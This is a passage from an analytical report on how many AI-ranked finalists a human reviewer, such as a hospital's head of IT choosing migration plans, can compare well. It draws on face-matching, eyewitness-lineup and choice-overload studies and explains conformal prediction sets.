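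Real lists can be this long. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) report in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* that the Italian police's system always returns 50 candidates. Noyes and Hill report in *Automatic recognition systems and human computer interaction in face matching* that South Wales Police used lists of 200. When officers there found a possible match, the software had ranked it first in 60% of cases and among the top ten in 90%, so the other 190 places supplied only a tenth of the matches. These figures may be misleading, because the officers' own verdicts were the only evidence that the matches were real, and an officer may look less carefully at the 150th face than at the third.

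In *Search templates that incorporate within-face variation improve visual search for faces*, Dunn, Kemp and White (2018) tested list sizes closer to what a hospital might consider. They showed 26 students either four photos of a celebrity or one image averaged from many photos. The students then had to find a new photo of that celebrity, which was always present, among 5, 10 or 20 faces.

| Faces shown (k) | Correct picks | Time for a correct pick | Information per pick |
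|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86.8% | 2.4 seconds | 1.5 bits |
| 10 | 76.2% | 3.5 seconds | 1.8 bits |
| 20 | 61.0% | 5.0 seconds | 1.7 bits |

The last column applies Miller's kind of calculation to these results. If p is the share of correct picks and the wrong picks fall evenly on the other faces, each pick conveys

log₂ k + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(k − 1))

bits about who the right person is. For ten faces this is 3.32 − 0.30 − 1.25, or about 1.8. The first term is the most that a reviewer could contribute, and the other two subtract the uncertainty that her mistakes leave behind. Going from five faces to ten gained about 0.3 bits per pick. Going from ten to twenty gained nothing, although the maximum rose from 3.3 bits to 4.3. These students reached their ceiling somewhere around ten faces.

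The limit depends on how well people know what they are looking for. The students knew some of the celebrities but not others, who were Dutch. Knowing the person raised accuracy by 15.8 percentage points with five faces and by 32.8 points with twenty. Combined with the averages in the table, these figures imply that students found a familiar face among twenty about as often (77%) as an unfamiliar one among five (79%). A head of IT who has already moved these records twice may be able to handle a much longer list than her successor.

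### Lookalikes and expertise

The wrong faces in Dunn and colleagues' lists weren't chosen to resemble the right one, and some were of the other sex. A ranker produces much harder lists. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) used commercial software to search more than a million Australian passport photos and return the eight most similar to each applicant. In half of the lists, they replaced the lowest-ranked face with an older photo of the applicant. Then they shuffled the positions.

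The 36 student participants answered 45.1% of the lists for adult applicants correctly, and did worse with teenagers and children. White later wrote in *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (The Conversation, 2018) that the average person picks the wrong face 40% of the time.

A second experiment tested people who do this for a living, with 18 seconds for each list:

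| Group | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who check lists as one of many tasks | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The passport officers had worked there for eight years on average, and staff who used the software made about 60 such checks a day, yet the officers did no better than untrained people. Accuracy didn't rise with years in the job in either professional group, though it ranged from 20% to 85% between individuals. The hospital therefore shouldn't assume that a senior reviewer can handle a longer list.

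It isn't clear why the examiners were better. They had more training and spent more of their day on faces, but they also worked alongside other specialists, got feedback, and may have stayed in the role because they were good at it. Natural ability can also make a large difference. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler and colleagues, 2023) reports that on the same kind of test, seven "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional talent for faces, scored 76%, which was not statistically different from the examiners' 69%. Students scored 46%. With groups this small, the results give the hospital a reason to test people, but little guidance on which training to buy.

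White and colleagues compare their results with an older experiment, in which people made about 30% errors on arrays of ten faces. In that experiment, the photos of the same person were taken only minutes apart, while passport photos can be ten years apart. But a photo's age matters only when the right person is on the list, and participants in the newer study also made many mistakes when that person wasn't. White and colleagues conclude that the lookalikes caused the mistakes. Software that searches a million faces finds closer lookalikes than a researcher who searches a few hundred. Noyes and Hill add that the task has become harder for reviewers as the algorithms have improved.

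The number of options a reviewer can compare is likely to fall when the pool grows or the ranker gets better, because the finalists become more alike. The top eight of 1,024 migration plans will probably be harder to tell apart than the top eight of twelve, so a test with small pools will overstate how many finalists the head of IT can compare when the pool is large.

Long lists are less harmful for migration plans than for faces. If two plans are nearly equal, picking the worse one matters little, but a lookalike is still the wrong person. Seeing other plans also helps the head of IT judge each one, while an officer deciding whether a face matches gets no such help from seeing other faces.

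Studies that compare single faces with lists of ten suggest that extra options mostly make face matching less accurate. *Individual differences in emotion regulation and face recognition* reports that Megreya and colleagues (2013) found people recognised a match 90% of the time when they saw one face and 79% when they saw ten. With photos taken months apart, the figures were 70% and 58%. However, Naser and colleagues describe an earlier pair of experiments in which overall accuracy was slightly higher with ten faces (82% against 79% with one), and a later pair in which it was much lower (66% against 84%).

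Plans are also harder than faces because each takes minutes to read instead of a fraction of a second. A reviewer who can search ten faces in 3.5 seconds may not get through ten plans in an afternoon.

### Lists without a right answer

Half of the lists that White and colleagues showed contained no match, so anyone who always answered "none of these" would have scored 50%, better than the students and the ordinary passport officers did. But that person would never have caught anyone applying for a second passport under a false name. Because overall accuracy depends on the mix of lists, a reviewer needs separate scores for lists with and without a right answer.

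If the list contains a match, she can pick the right face, pick a wrong one, or miss the match by saying that nobody fits, and if it doesn't, she can correctly say that nobody fits or wrongly pick someone. The examiners missed matches as often as everyone else. They did better because they picked fewer wrong faces, whether or not the right one was there, so perhaps their expertise lies mainly in noticing differences.

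Longer lists seem to make refusing particularly difficult. Fitzgerald, Rubínová and colleagues (2025), in *Eyewitness Lineup Identity (ELI) database*, showed 1,584 students short videos of thefts and then lineups of photos, some without the thief. Overall accuracy was 65.8% with six photos, 60.5% with nine and 56.2% with twelve, though the last step could be chance. Between six and nine photos, almost the entire drop came from lineups without the thief:

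| Photos in the lineup | Correct when the thief was there | Correct when the thief wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60.7% | 70.9% |
| 9 | 59.9% | 61.2% |

The more photos a witness sees, the more likely it is that one of them looks about right. Lineup size matters even when the list is very short. Menne, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of lineup size on the processes underlying eyewitness decisions*, compared lineups of three with lineups of six, and lineups of two with lineups of five. In both experiments, people detected the culprit better and guessed less in the smaller lineup. Witnesses work from memory, unlike the head of IT, so the exact percentages won't apply to her.

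Police lineups have a protection that finalist lists lack. They usually contain one suspect, and the police know that everyone else is innocent, so most wrong picks harm no one. Fitzgerald and colleagues estimated that an innocent suspect's risk of being picked was 4.9% in lineups of six and 3.4% in lineups of twelve, a difference that could be chance. Longer lineups led to more mistakes without putting innocent suspects in greater danger. The hospital, however, will carry out whichever plan the head of IT picks from the list, even a bad one.

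In real searches, most lists contain no match. White and colleagues cite an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. An officer who checks 60 lists a day would then see a real match about once every seven working days. In an experiment by Naser and colleagues with lists of 50, people picked someone in 28% to 41% of the lists without a match, depending on the layout. At 28%, 400 lists would produce about 112 false alarms and at most one real match.

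Officers probably don't behave like that, because people who rarely see a match learn not to expect one. But this makes them more likely to miss a real match. White and colleagues cite laboratory studies of photo-ID checks in which people missed more mismatched photos when mismatches were rare, and warn that officers may do worse at work than in their test. Likewise, a reviewer whose ranker almost always supplies a good plan may stop checking for lists where every plan is bad.

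### Measuring one's own reviewers

Since none of the published figures transfers directly, the hospital has to test the head of IT on the hospital's own plans. As in the pilot, it can use past migrations with a known good plan. For each migration, it can follow White and colleagues by taking the ranker's finalists from a full-sized pool, replacing the lowest-ranked one with the known good plan, and shuffling the order. Coverage is then 100%, so any failure to pick a good plan is the reviewer's error. In other cases, the hospital leaves out every acceptable plan, so the right answer is "none of these". The hospital should tell the head of IT that some lists contain no acceptable plan, but not how many.

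The hospital then randomly assigns each case a list size, for example two, four or eight plans. Without random assignment, harder cases might get longer lists, as happens with prediction sets. Nobody should see the same case twice, so if several people take the test, one can see a case with four plans and another can see it with eight. The lists should omit scores to limit anchoring.

For each list, the hospital records the head of IT's answer and how long she took. The extra time for each added plan is more useful than the total. In Dunn and colleagues' results, each face beyond the fifth added about 0.22 seconds, and each face beyond the tenth added about 0.15. Some of that drop may come from counting only correct picks, which tend to be fast. But if the head of IT spends half an hour on each of two plans and ten minutes on each of eight, she is skimming, and the hospital can see this before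 it scores any answers.

Patterns in the errors give further clues, although they are rules of thumb and no study has tested them on lists of plans:

| As the list gets longer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| She picks more wrong plans when a good one is there | She can't tell the finalists apart |
| She refuses more lists that contain a good plan | The list tires her, or she is putting off the choice |
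| She refuses fewer lists that contain no good plan | She assumes that one of so many must be acceptable |
| Her accuracy holds but her time rises steeply | The list is within her ability but may not fit her working day |

The time the test takes is a serious problem. If the reviewer's true accuracy is about 75%, the hospital needs roughly 72 lists at each size to estimate it to within ten percentage points. For lists of two, four and eight, that is 1,008 plans, which would take her 67 hours at four minutes each, almost as long as reading the whole pool of 1,024 once. Adding lists that contain no good plan would take longer still. A ten-point margin is also crude. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop like the one between five and ten faces, from 86.8% to 76.2%, the hospital would need over 200 lists at each size.

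A passport office can do this by inserting known matches into the lists that officers already check, as White and colleagues suggest. If each officer checks 60 lists a day and the office includes three known cases among them, it would have 72 results per officer after 24 working days. This also measures officers while matches are still fairly rare, unlike an exam in which half the lists contain one. The results can help the office choose staff, which White and colleagues recommend because accuracy varies greatly between people and has little to do with experience.

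A hospital that moves its records once a decade has no such stream of decisions. It could test only lists of two and four plans and divide the work among six IT managers from different hospitals. Each would need about five hours for the lists that contain a good plan. The results would show how many plans the average manager can compare, but the hospital's own head of IT might be far better or worse, so she should do at least some of the lists herself. If the hospital can't manage even this much testing, it has little basis for using more than a very short list.

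The last thing to measure is fatigue. Noyes and Hill cite experiments in which people matched faces less accurately after doing it for a long time. One of them, by Alenezi and colleagues (2015), found that enforced rest and switching desks could not maintain accuracy. Anthropic's testers refused far fewer dangerous commands late in a session, which suggests that the problem isn't confined to faces. The hospital should therefore give the head of IT lists of the same size at the start and end of a working day and compare the scores. If the head of IT does no better with four plans in the late afternoon than with eight in the morning, moving the decision to the morning may help more than removing plans from the list.

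## Setting a fixed number of finalists

Once the hospital roughly knows how often the head of IT picks the right plan from lists of different lengths, it can calculate how many plans to show her. Write C(k) for coverage with k finalists and S(k) for selection accuracy. The chance that she ends up with the best plan is

P(k) = C(k) × S(k)

C(k) is the share of past cases in which the ranker put the best plan among its top k. S(k) comes from testing the reviewer, including on cases where the ranker would have missed the good plan. Those cases may be hard for her too, so the test may understate S(k) a little.

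Coverage can only rise as the list grows, but usually by less each time, because a decent ranker puts the best plan first more often than fourth, and fourth more often than tenth. Selection accuracy starts at 1, because a reviewer who has to take the only plan on the list can't pick the wrong one, and falls as plans are added. It falls for machines too. In *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), an AI system asked for the cheapest home found it 93.7% of the time among ten listings but 53.5% among eighty.

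*Shortlisting* (2026) describes the same trade-off in elections where a small group draws up a shortlist and voters choose the winners from it.

### When to stop adding plans

One more finalist helps if C(k+1) × S(k+1) is larger than C(k) × S(k). Dividing both sides by C(k) and S(k+1) gives a stopping rule. The hospital should add another plan only while

C(k+1)/C(k) > S(k)/S(k+1)

In words, coverage has to grow by a larger factor than selection accuracy shrinks. Here is an example with invented numbers:

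| Plans shown (k) | Coverage | Selection accuracy | She gets the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 100% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 76% | 90% | 68.4% |
| 3 | 84% | 86% | 72.2% |
| 4 | 88% | 83% | 73.0% |
| 5 | 90.5% | 80% | 72.4% |
| 7 | 93% | 74% | 68.8% |
| 10 | 95% | 66% | 62.7% |

Adding a fourth plan multiplies coverage by 1.048 and divides selection accuracy by 1.036, so it is worth including. Adding a fifth multiplies coverage by 1.028 and divides selection accuracy by 1.038, so the hospital should stop at four. Over 1,000 migrations, the fifth plan would be the best one 25 times, and the head of IT would recognise it in about 20 of those cases. But in the 880 cases where the best plan was already among the first four, the extra option would make her miss it about 26 more times.

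Showing three or five plans instead of four loses less than one percentage point. Showing ten loses ten points, nearly all of what she adds to the ranker. The hospital therefore needs to get the list size only roughly right. Reliably telling a selection accuracy of 83% from one of 80% would take about 2,600 test lists at each size, so testing lists of two, four and eight plans is more useful than testing three, four and five. If two sizes score about the same, the shorter list saves reading time.

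The rule finds the first peak, which may not be the highest. If the ranker's top four plans are all variants of one idea, the second, third and fourth add hardly any coverage, while the fifth may add a lot. The hospital would then stop too early, so it should calculate the whole table if it can.

The formula also assumes that the head of IT reads the list. In the search model of *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025), adding options always makes a person less willing to start looking, provided the new ones take at least as much effort to examine as the easiest one already listed. If the head of IT leaves long lists unread, the hospital should multiply P(k) by the chance that she makes a choice in time, which would favour a shorter list.

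### A better ranker, a rushed reviewer and a fixed amount of time

The best list size depends on both the ranker and the reviewer. Suppose the hospital buys a better ranker, with coverage of 80%, 90%, 93%, 94.5% and 95.5% for lists of one to five plans. Or suppose it keeps the old ranker but rushes the head of IT, and her selection accuracy falls to 82%, 74%, 68% and 62% for lists of two to five plans. These numbers are invented too.

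| Plans shown | Original case | Better ranker | Rushed reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 80.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 68.4% | 81.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 | 72.2% | 80.0% | 62.2% |
| 4 | 73.0% | 78.4% | 59.8% |
| 5 | 72.4% | 76.4% | 56.1% |

Both changes reduce the best number of plans to show from four to two. If the hospital upgraded the ranker but kept showing four plans, it would do worse than if it took the new ranker's first choice. It should therefore recalculate the list size whenever it replaces the ranker.

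*Optimal Selection Using Algorithmic Rankings with Side Information* (2025) proves a similar result for a firm that picks from a ranked list of candidates and also knows which are busy. The more accurate the ranking, the less far down the list the firm should be willing to go.

The better-ranker column may even be too optimistic, because it assumes the head of IT's selection accuracy stays the same, and people may look less carefully when every finalist is good. In *Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 17 people chose from sets of 6 to 24 posters. Some sets contained only posters the person had rated highly, and others only posters they had rated poorly. With the attractive sets, people decided faster (5.9 seconds against 7.4) and looked at fewer of the options (69% against 81%). As the attractive sets grew, people's choices fell further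 short of the best poster available, while the size of the unattractive sets made little difference. However, ratings varied more within the attractive sets, so missing the best poster there led to a larger shortfall, which may explain part of the result.

Sometimes the reviewer's total time is fixed, and each added plan takes minutes away from the others. Ramírez‐Ruiz and Moreno‐Bote (2022), in *Optimal Allocation of Finite Sampling Capacity in Accumulator Models*, calculate how many options to examine in that case. In their model, a person divides a fixed amount of time among some options, gets a noisy impression of each, and picks the one that looks best. A longer list is likelier to contain something excellent, but the person's impressions get noisier. When time is very short for the difficulty of the task, the gain over picking at random is proportional to

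e(k)/√k

where e(k) is the average value of the largest of k random draws from a standard normal distribution. This peaks at five options, however good and bad options are distributed. The peak is again flat. Three options or ten give about 94% of the gain that five do, and two give 77%.

The best number of options rises with the time available, but more slowly. If quality is spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum, showing twice as many options makes sense only with about eight times as much time. All this assumes that the options look equally promising at the start. Ramírez‐Ruiz and Moreno‐Bote expect the best number to be lower when people already know something about the options, as they do when they have a ranking. Five is therefore probably too many for a rushed reviewer with a good ranker.

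People seem to handle this trade-off fairly well without being taught. In *Balance between breadth and depth in human many-alternative decisions* (Vidal, Soto-Faraco and colleagues, 2022), participants got between 2 and 32 coins, and each coin bought one apricot from a supplier of their choice. After spending their coins, they learned which apricots were good, and then bought 100 more from one of the suppliers they had sampled. With two or three coins, they spent nearly every coin on a different supplier. With the largest budgets, they tried only about 40% as many suppliers as they had coins. Doubling the budget raised the number of suppliers they tried by about two thirds. They also tried fewer suppliers when good ones were common than when good ones were rare. Their choices differed somewhat from the calculated optimum, but they did only slightly worse as a result. A head of IT who can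 decide for herself how many plans to open may therefore come close to a sensible number, at least if she knows how good the ranker usually is.

### Looking for the best plan, a good plan or a fatal flaw

The hospital may need only a plan that moves the records safely and on budget, rather than the best of 1,024. Coverage is then the chance that at least one finalist is acceptable, and it rises much faster as finalists are added. Suppose each of the top plans has a 70% chance of being acceptable, independently of the others. Coverage is 70% with one plan, 91% with two and 97% with three, so further finalists can add at most three points. Selection also gets easier, because more than one finalist may be acceptable.

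Real plans from the same ranker tend to share their faults, though. If the ranker is wrong about how the old database stores allergies, all of its finalists may lose the allergy records. In the extreme case, the top plans are either all acceptable or all unacceptable, and coverage stays at 70% however many the hospital shows. If they are all unacceptable, the head of IT would have to refuse the list.

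People often settle for something good enough. Thomas, Molter and Krajbich (2021), in *Uncovering the computational mechanisms underlying many-alternative choice*, tracked the eyes of 49 people as they chose a snack from sets of 9, 16, 25 or 36. At every set size, people chose the best of the snacks they had looked at about 84% of the time. But the share of snacks they looked at fell by about 1.5 percentage points for each snack added. They missed the best snacks more often in large sets, mainly because they never looked at them. In one model that fitted their choices well, people become more likely to stop searching as time passes and as the best item they have seen gets better. Stopping early is sensible if a hospital wants a good plan, but if it wants the best one, it should not count a plan as considered when the head of IT is unlikely to open it.

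Catching a dangerous plan requires reading it in depth, and a long list can leave too little time for that. Suppose a hospital's head of IT has two hours, one plan in ten has a hidden fatal flaw, and each half hour she spends on a flawed plan gives her an even chance of finding the flaw. If she reads four plans for half an hour each and picks one that seems sound, it has a fatal flaw about 5% of the time. If she spends both hours on one plan and can veto it, the hospital carries out a flawed plan only 0.6% of the time, but about 9% of the time she vetoes the plan and has no other plan to use.

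She can get much of both benefits by dividing her time unevenly. If she reads four plans for 15 minutes each, picks one and spends the remaining hour checking it, a flawed plan gets through about 2% of the time, and she still has three alternatives if her first choice fails the check. These figures are invented and assume that the plans' flaws are independent, but the general point should hold. Comparing plans and looking for fatal flaws are different jobs, so the hospital should set aside time for both.

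### Describing the goal instead of reading more plans

The head of IT can also get a better list by telling the system more precisely what she wants. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria, 2026) models this choice for online shopping.

In their model, every product has d features, and so does the user's ideal product. The closer a product is to the ideal, the more the user values it. The user sends an AI assistant a description of what they want, which can be vague or precise. The assistant then draws k recommendations at random from its beliefs about the ideal product, and the user takes the best one. The user's payoff is

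value of the best recommendation − λₛ log k − λ_c × information in the description

where λₛ is the price of searching and λ_c the price of describing. The information in the description is the amount by which it changes the assistant's beliefs. The search cost is proportional to log k, the same measure as the reviewer's share of the bits.

If describing what they want takes more effort, the user should describe less and look at more recommendations. If searching takes more effort, the user should do the reverse. Someone who finds it very hard to say what they want should say nothing and browse. At the other extreme, "deep research" AI tools write reports that take so long to judge that the user does best to write a careful request and get a single report.

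When both activities are worth some effort, the best number of recommendations is about e^(αd), where d is the number of features and α depends on how much effort each activity takes. Dong and colleagues give 15 recommendations for 15 features and α = 0.15 as a realistic example, but the formula gives only about nine for those values, and getting 15 would require an α of about 0.18. Either list would be much longer than those that did best in the coverage calculation.

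This is partly because the user in the model always picks the best recommendation, however long the list is. Only the search cost keeps the list short, and it grows logarithmically, like reaction times in Hick's law. If the second plan adds half an hour to the head of IT's review, a logarithmic cost implies that 15 plans take her about two hours longer than one, but reading the other 14 at half an hour each would take seven hours.

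The best list length can change completely depending on how the effort of reviewing is assumed to grow with the list. Suppose the finalists are random draws from a pool whose quality is normally distributed, the reviewer always picks the best, and the effort of reviewing a second plan offsets a tenth of a standard deviation of quality. If every further plan takes the same effort, the best list has six plans. If the effort grows logarithmically, so that each doubling of the list offsets a tenth of a standard deviation, the payoff is still rising at 1,024 plans and the hospital should show her the whole pool. Dong and colleagues note that if search effort grew in proportion to the number of recommendations, the effort per item would have to shrink exponentially with the number of features for their long lists to remain worthwhile.

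### Which cost fits which task

*How Relevant is Hick's Law for HCI?* (Liu, Gori and colleagues, 2020) reviews when search time grows logarithmically with the number of items. It can do so when people can discard much of the list at each step, as with an alphabetical menu. Search time grows in proportion to the number of items if people have to look at them one by one, and roughly with the square of that number if they compare every item with every other.

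| What the reviewer does | Work for 4 finalists | Work for 8 | Work for 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a known item by repeated halving | 2 steps | 3 steps | about 4 steps |
| Reads every finalist | 4 readings | 8 readings | 15 readings |
| Compares every pair | 6 comparisons | 28 comparisons | 105 comparisons |

A reviewer who only wants the winner can compare each new plan with the best one so far, instead of comparing every pair. This takes 14 comparisons for 15 plans.

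Liu and colleagues show that the logarithmic growth of choice time in Hick's law is a reason to show all the options at once, although designers often cite the law as a reason to offer fewer. If choosing from N cars on a web page takes a + b log₂ N seconds, choosing from 32 cars on one page takes a + 5b seconds. If the designer instead splits them at random over four pages of eight, the user goes through two and a half pages on average, which takes 2.5a + 7.5b seconds.

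The time a choice takes also depends on how familiar the options are. Sears and Shneiderman (1994), in *Split Menus*, offer evidence that the time to select an item from a computer menu grows logarithmically with its position for items people use often, and linearly for items they rarely use. People move straight to a familiar item but have to scan for an unfamiliar one. The head of IT has never seen her finalist plans before, and she can't rule out half of them by reading the one in the middle, so the time she needs grows at least in proportion to the number of plans.

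Her effort is better modeled as growing with the logarithm of the number of plans if she already knows what she is looking for and the plans are sorted by it, for example by price. The hospital shouldn't infer this pattern just because long lists take her little extra time. In Thomas and colleagues' snack experiment, each extra item added only 0.085 seconds, partly because people skipped more of the items in longer lists.

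With a proportional reading cost, a better brief can save a lot of time. Suppose the hospital hasn't decided whether to favour speed or low cost, whether to move all the wards at once or one by one, and whether to use its own staff or a contractor. Covering every combination takes eight plans. Each question that the head of IT settles beforehand halves that number. If settling one takes 45 minutes of discussion and reading a plan takes 30, the totals are:

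| Questions settled | Plans to read | Discussion | Reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 minutes | 240 minutes | 240 minutes |
| 1 | 4 | 45 minutes | 120 minutes | 165 minutes |
| 2 | 2 | 90 minutes | 60 minutes | 150 minutes |
| 3 | 1 | 135 minutes | 30 minutes | 165 minutes |

The first question saves four readings, the second two and the third only one, so she should settle the first two and leave the third open. If reading effort grew logarithmically with the number of finalists, every question would save the same amount, and she should settle either all of them or none. Dong and colleagues find the same all-or-nothing pattern when there are many features and the assistant can give extra weight to the user's description. When the assistant instead samples from its beliefs, a mix of describing and searching is often best.

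For oversight, the hospital shouldn't treat a precise brief as a reason to show only one plan, even if that would save time. In Dong and colleagues' model, the assistant can be wrong about what the user wants but never about what a product is like, whereas a hospital's ranker can be wrong about both. Even a precise brief won't reveal that the top plan loses the allergy records, but comparing that plan with a second one might.

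She may also be unable to write a precise brief until she has compared some plans. She could first read two or three rough ones, use them to settle the open questions, and then ask for a new short list.

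## Letting the number vary with the ranker's uncertainty

A fixed list of four plans is a compromise between moves that need only one plan and moves that need more than four. Suppose the hospital belongs to a group that moves patient records hundreds of times. Half of the moves are routine, and for these the ranker usually puts the best plan first. The other half are unusual, and the best plan is often further down the ranking. The coverage figures in the table are invented, but they average out to those used for the fixed list of four. Selection accuracy is also the same.

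| Plans shown | Routine: coverage | Routine: she gets the best plan | Unusual: coverage | Unusual: she gets the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90.0% | 30% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 56% | 50.4% |
| 4 | 99% | 82.2% | 77% | 63.9% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 79.6% | 81.5% | 65.2% |
| 7 | 100% | 74.0% | 86% | 63.6% |

If the group always shows four plans, its reviewers find the best one 73.0% of the time. If it shows one plan for routine moves and five for unusual ones, they find the best one 77.6% of the time and read an average of three plans instead of four. Extra plans for routine moves mostly give reviewers more chances to make a mistake, but for unusual moves a list of four leaves out the best plan slightly too often.

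The group can do this only if it can tell the two kinds of move apart before anyone reads the plans. The ranker's confidence can help distinguish them. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that turns this confidence into a *prediction set*, a finalist list whose length varies from case to case.

### From past cases to a threshold

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe the usual version of the method. It needs a ranker that gives each option a probability of being the right one, and some past cases with known answers that the ranker didn't see in training. For each past case, one takes the probability that the ranker gave to the right answer and subtracts it from 1. The result is high when the ranker did badly. Suppose the group knows the best plan for nine past moves:

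| Past move | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the best plan | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Score | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.93 |

The group then chooses a target for coverage, say 80%. With m past cases in order from the lowest score to the highest, the threshold is the score in position

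(m + 1) × target coverage, rounded up

Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.78. For a new move, the list includes every plan that scores 0.78 or less, which means every plan with a probability of at least 0.22. Here is what happens with three new moves:

| Ranker's probabilities for the plans | Plans on the list |
|---|---|
| 0.81, 0.10, 0.05, 0.04 | 1 |
| 0.38, 0.27, 0.24, 0.11 | 3 |
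| 0.21, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.19 | 0 |

The ranker is confident about the first move, so the reviewer sees one plan. It is uncertain which of several plans is best for the second, so she sees three. It is so uncertain about the third that no plan passes, so the group needs a rule for empty lists, such as showing the reviewer every plan.

The method works because, if nothing sets the new move apart from the nine old ones, the score of its best plan is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten scores are ranked. The plan gets onto the list if its score takes one of the first eight places, which happens 80% of the time. For a 95% target, the cutoff would be the tenth of nine scores, which doesn't exist, so the list would have to include every plan. The group would need at least 19 past moves before it could leave any plan off the list at that target.

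### What the coverage guarantee promises

The guarantee holds however bad the ranker is, because a bad ranker gets longer lists, and better information shortens them. *Decision-Centric Research* (2026) tested this on decisions in scientific work, with a coverage target of 95%. It reports that a model that took the current state of the work into account produced lists 57.4% smaller on average than a version that used only the question, at similar coverage.

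But the 80% is an average over many new moves and over all the sets of past cases the group might have collected. With only nine past cases, the threshold it actually got could easily give 70% or 90%. The standard deviation across such sets is about 12 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points for sets of 999 past cases.

The guarantee also doesn't apply to any particular list. Hullman and colleagues point out that some applied papers wrongly present conformal sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty. If four moves in five are routine, lists that contain the best plan for 97.5% of routine moves and 60% of unusual ones meet a 90% target overall. A reviewer handling an unusual move would be wrong to think her list has a 90% chance of containing the best plan, because the rate for unusual moves is only 60%.

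The set is particularly likely to omit the right answer in rare cases. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) considers an ideal expert who always recognises the right answer when the set contains it. Her accuracy on each type of case equals the coverage for that type, so even she can't make up for poor coverage of a rare disease. Scoring the options differently raised simulated accuracy for the worst-covered types and lowered it only slightly for the best-covered ones. Coverage can also be guaranteed separately for groups of cases, such as routine and unusual moves, but this takes more data.

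The guarantee fails if new cases differ from the old ones, for example because the group has bought a new database. Even when it holds, it covers only how often the list contains the *best* plan in the pool. If all 1,024 plans would lose the allergy records, a list that contains the best of them still counts as a success.

### Varying lists against lists of three

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people do better with lists of varying length than with lists of fixed length. Each of 450 people recruited online did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photo that appeared for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in a Reddit comment, or saying what type of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. On each task, 50 people got no help, 50 saw a model's top three answers, and 50 saw a conformal set, whose length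 varied with the model's uncertainty.

Cresswell and colleagues calibrated the conformal sets to contain the right answer as often as the lists of three did, and they told people how often that was. They hid the model's ranking of the answers and its confidence. People could choose an answer that wasn't on the list.

| Task | Model's first choice is right | List of three contains the answer | Varying list contains the answer | Average length of varying list |
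|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 |
| Names | 91.1% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 |

People were more accurate with the varying lists on all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations, and these differences are all unlikely to be due to chance. For emotions, they scored 59.1% with varying lists and 55.4% with lists of three, even though the varying lists contained the right answer slightly less often. They weren't consistently faster with varying lists.

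Most of the benefit came from cases where the model was confident enough to show a single answer. When Cresswell and colleagues repeated the emotions task with a less efficient method that produced fewer lists of one, accuracy fell to 56.9%. Repeating the objects task with a weaker model lowered accuracy more for people shown lists of varying length than for people always shown three answers.

For oversight, this is a mixed result. The varying lists helped mainly by giving people only one option when the model was probably right. On emotions and names, the model alone did better than people using its lists. People with lists beat the model at naming objects, but so did people without any help. When the model was bad at recognising a particular object, such as a battery or a bandage, its lists tended to make people worse at recognising it too.

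### Fitting the list to the reviewer's mistakes

Lowering the coverage target from 95% may lead to better decisions, because it shortens the lists. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) aim to find the target at which people make the fewest mistakes.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez asked 2,751 people to say which of 16 things, such as a chair, a bear or a truck, appeared in photos blurred by noise. On their own, people were right 76.0% of the time and the AI classifier 84.8%. The researchers used 120 photos to set thresholds, which allows only 120 thresholds. They then collected 194,407 answers, covering every list that these thresholds could produce for any photo. When the list contained the right answer, people did better with shorter lists, except on easy photos.

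Testing 120 thresholds one by one would take a lot of answers. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez need fewer because they assume that a person who finds the right answer on a long list would also find it on a shorter list that still contains it, and that a person who misses it on a short list would also miss it on a longer one. They start with the middle threshold. Whether the person is right or wrong, they can infer from her answer how she would have done with at least half of the other thresholds. They repeat this with the thresholds that remain, so about seven answers give one result for each of the 120.

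Nobody can check the assumption directly, because a person can't see the same photo for the first time twice. The assumption is plausible for photos but less so for migration plans, because comparing plans helps the head of IT judge each one. If a shorter list left out a revealing comparison, she could make a mistake she would have avoided with the longer list.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) shows that even the best threshold may not give the best list. Suppose the ranker correctly gives a patient a 40% chance of having disease A, 35% of having B and 25% of having C. When the disease is A, the doctor can't tell and picks at random. When it is B or C, she is right 60% of the time and otherwise picks A, never confusing B with C.

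| Diseases on the list | The doctor is right |
|---|---|
| A | 40% |
| A, B | 41% |
| A, B, C | 49% |
| B, C | 60% |

The best list leaves out A, the ranker's favourite, because including it would mainly mislead the doctor. Conformal prediction can't produce this list because it always starts with the most probable option and works down.

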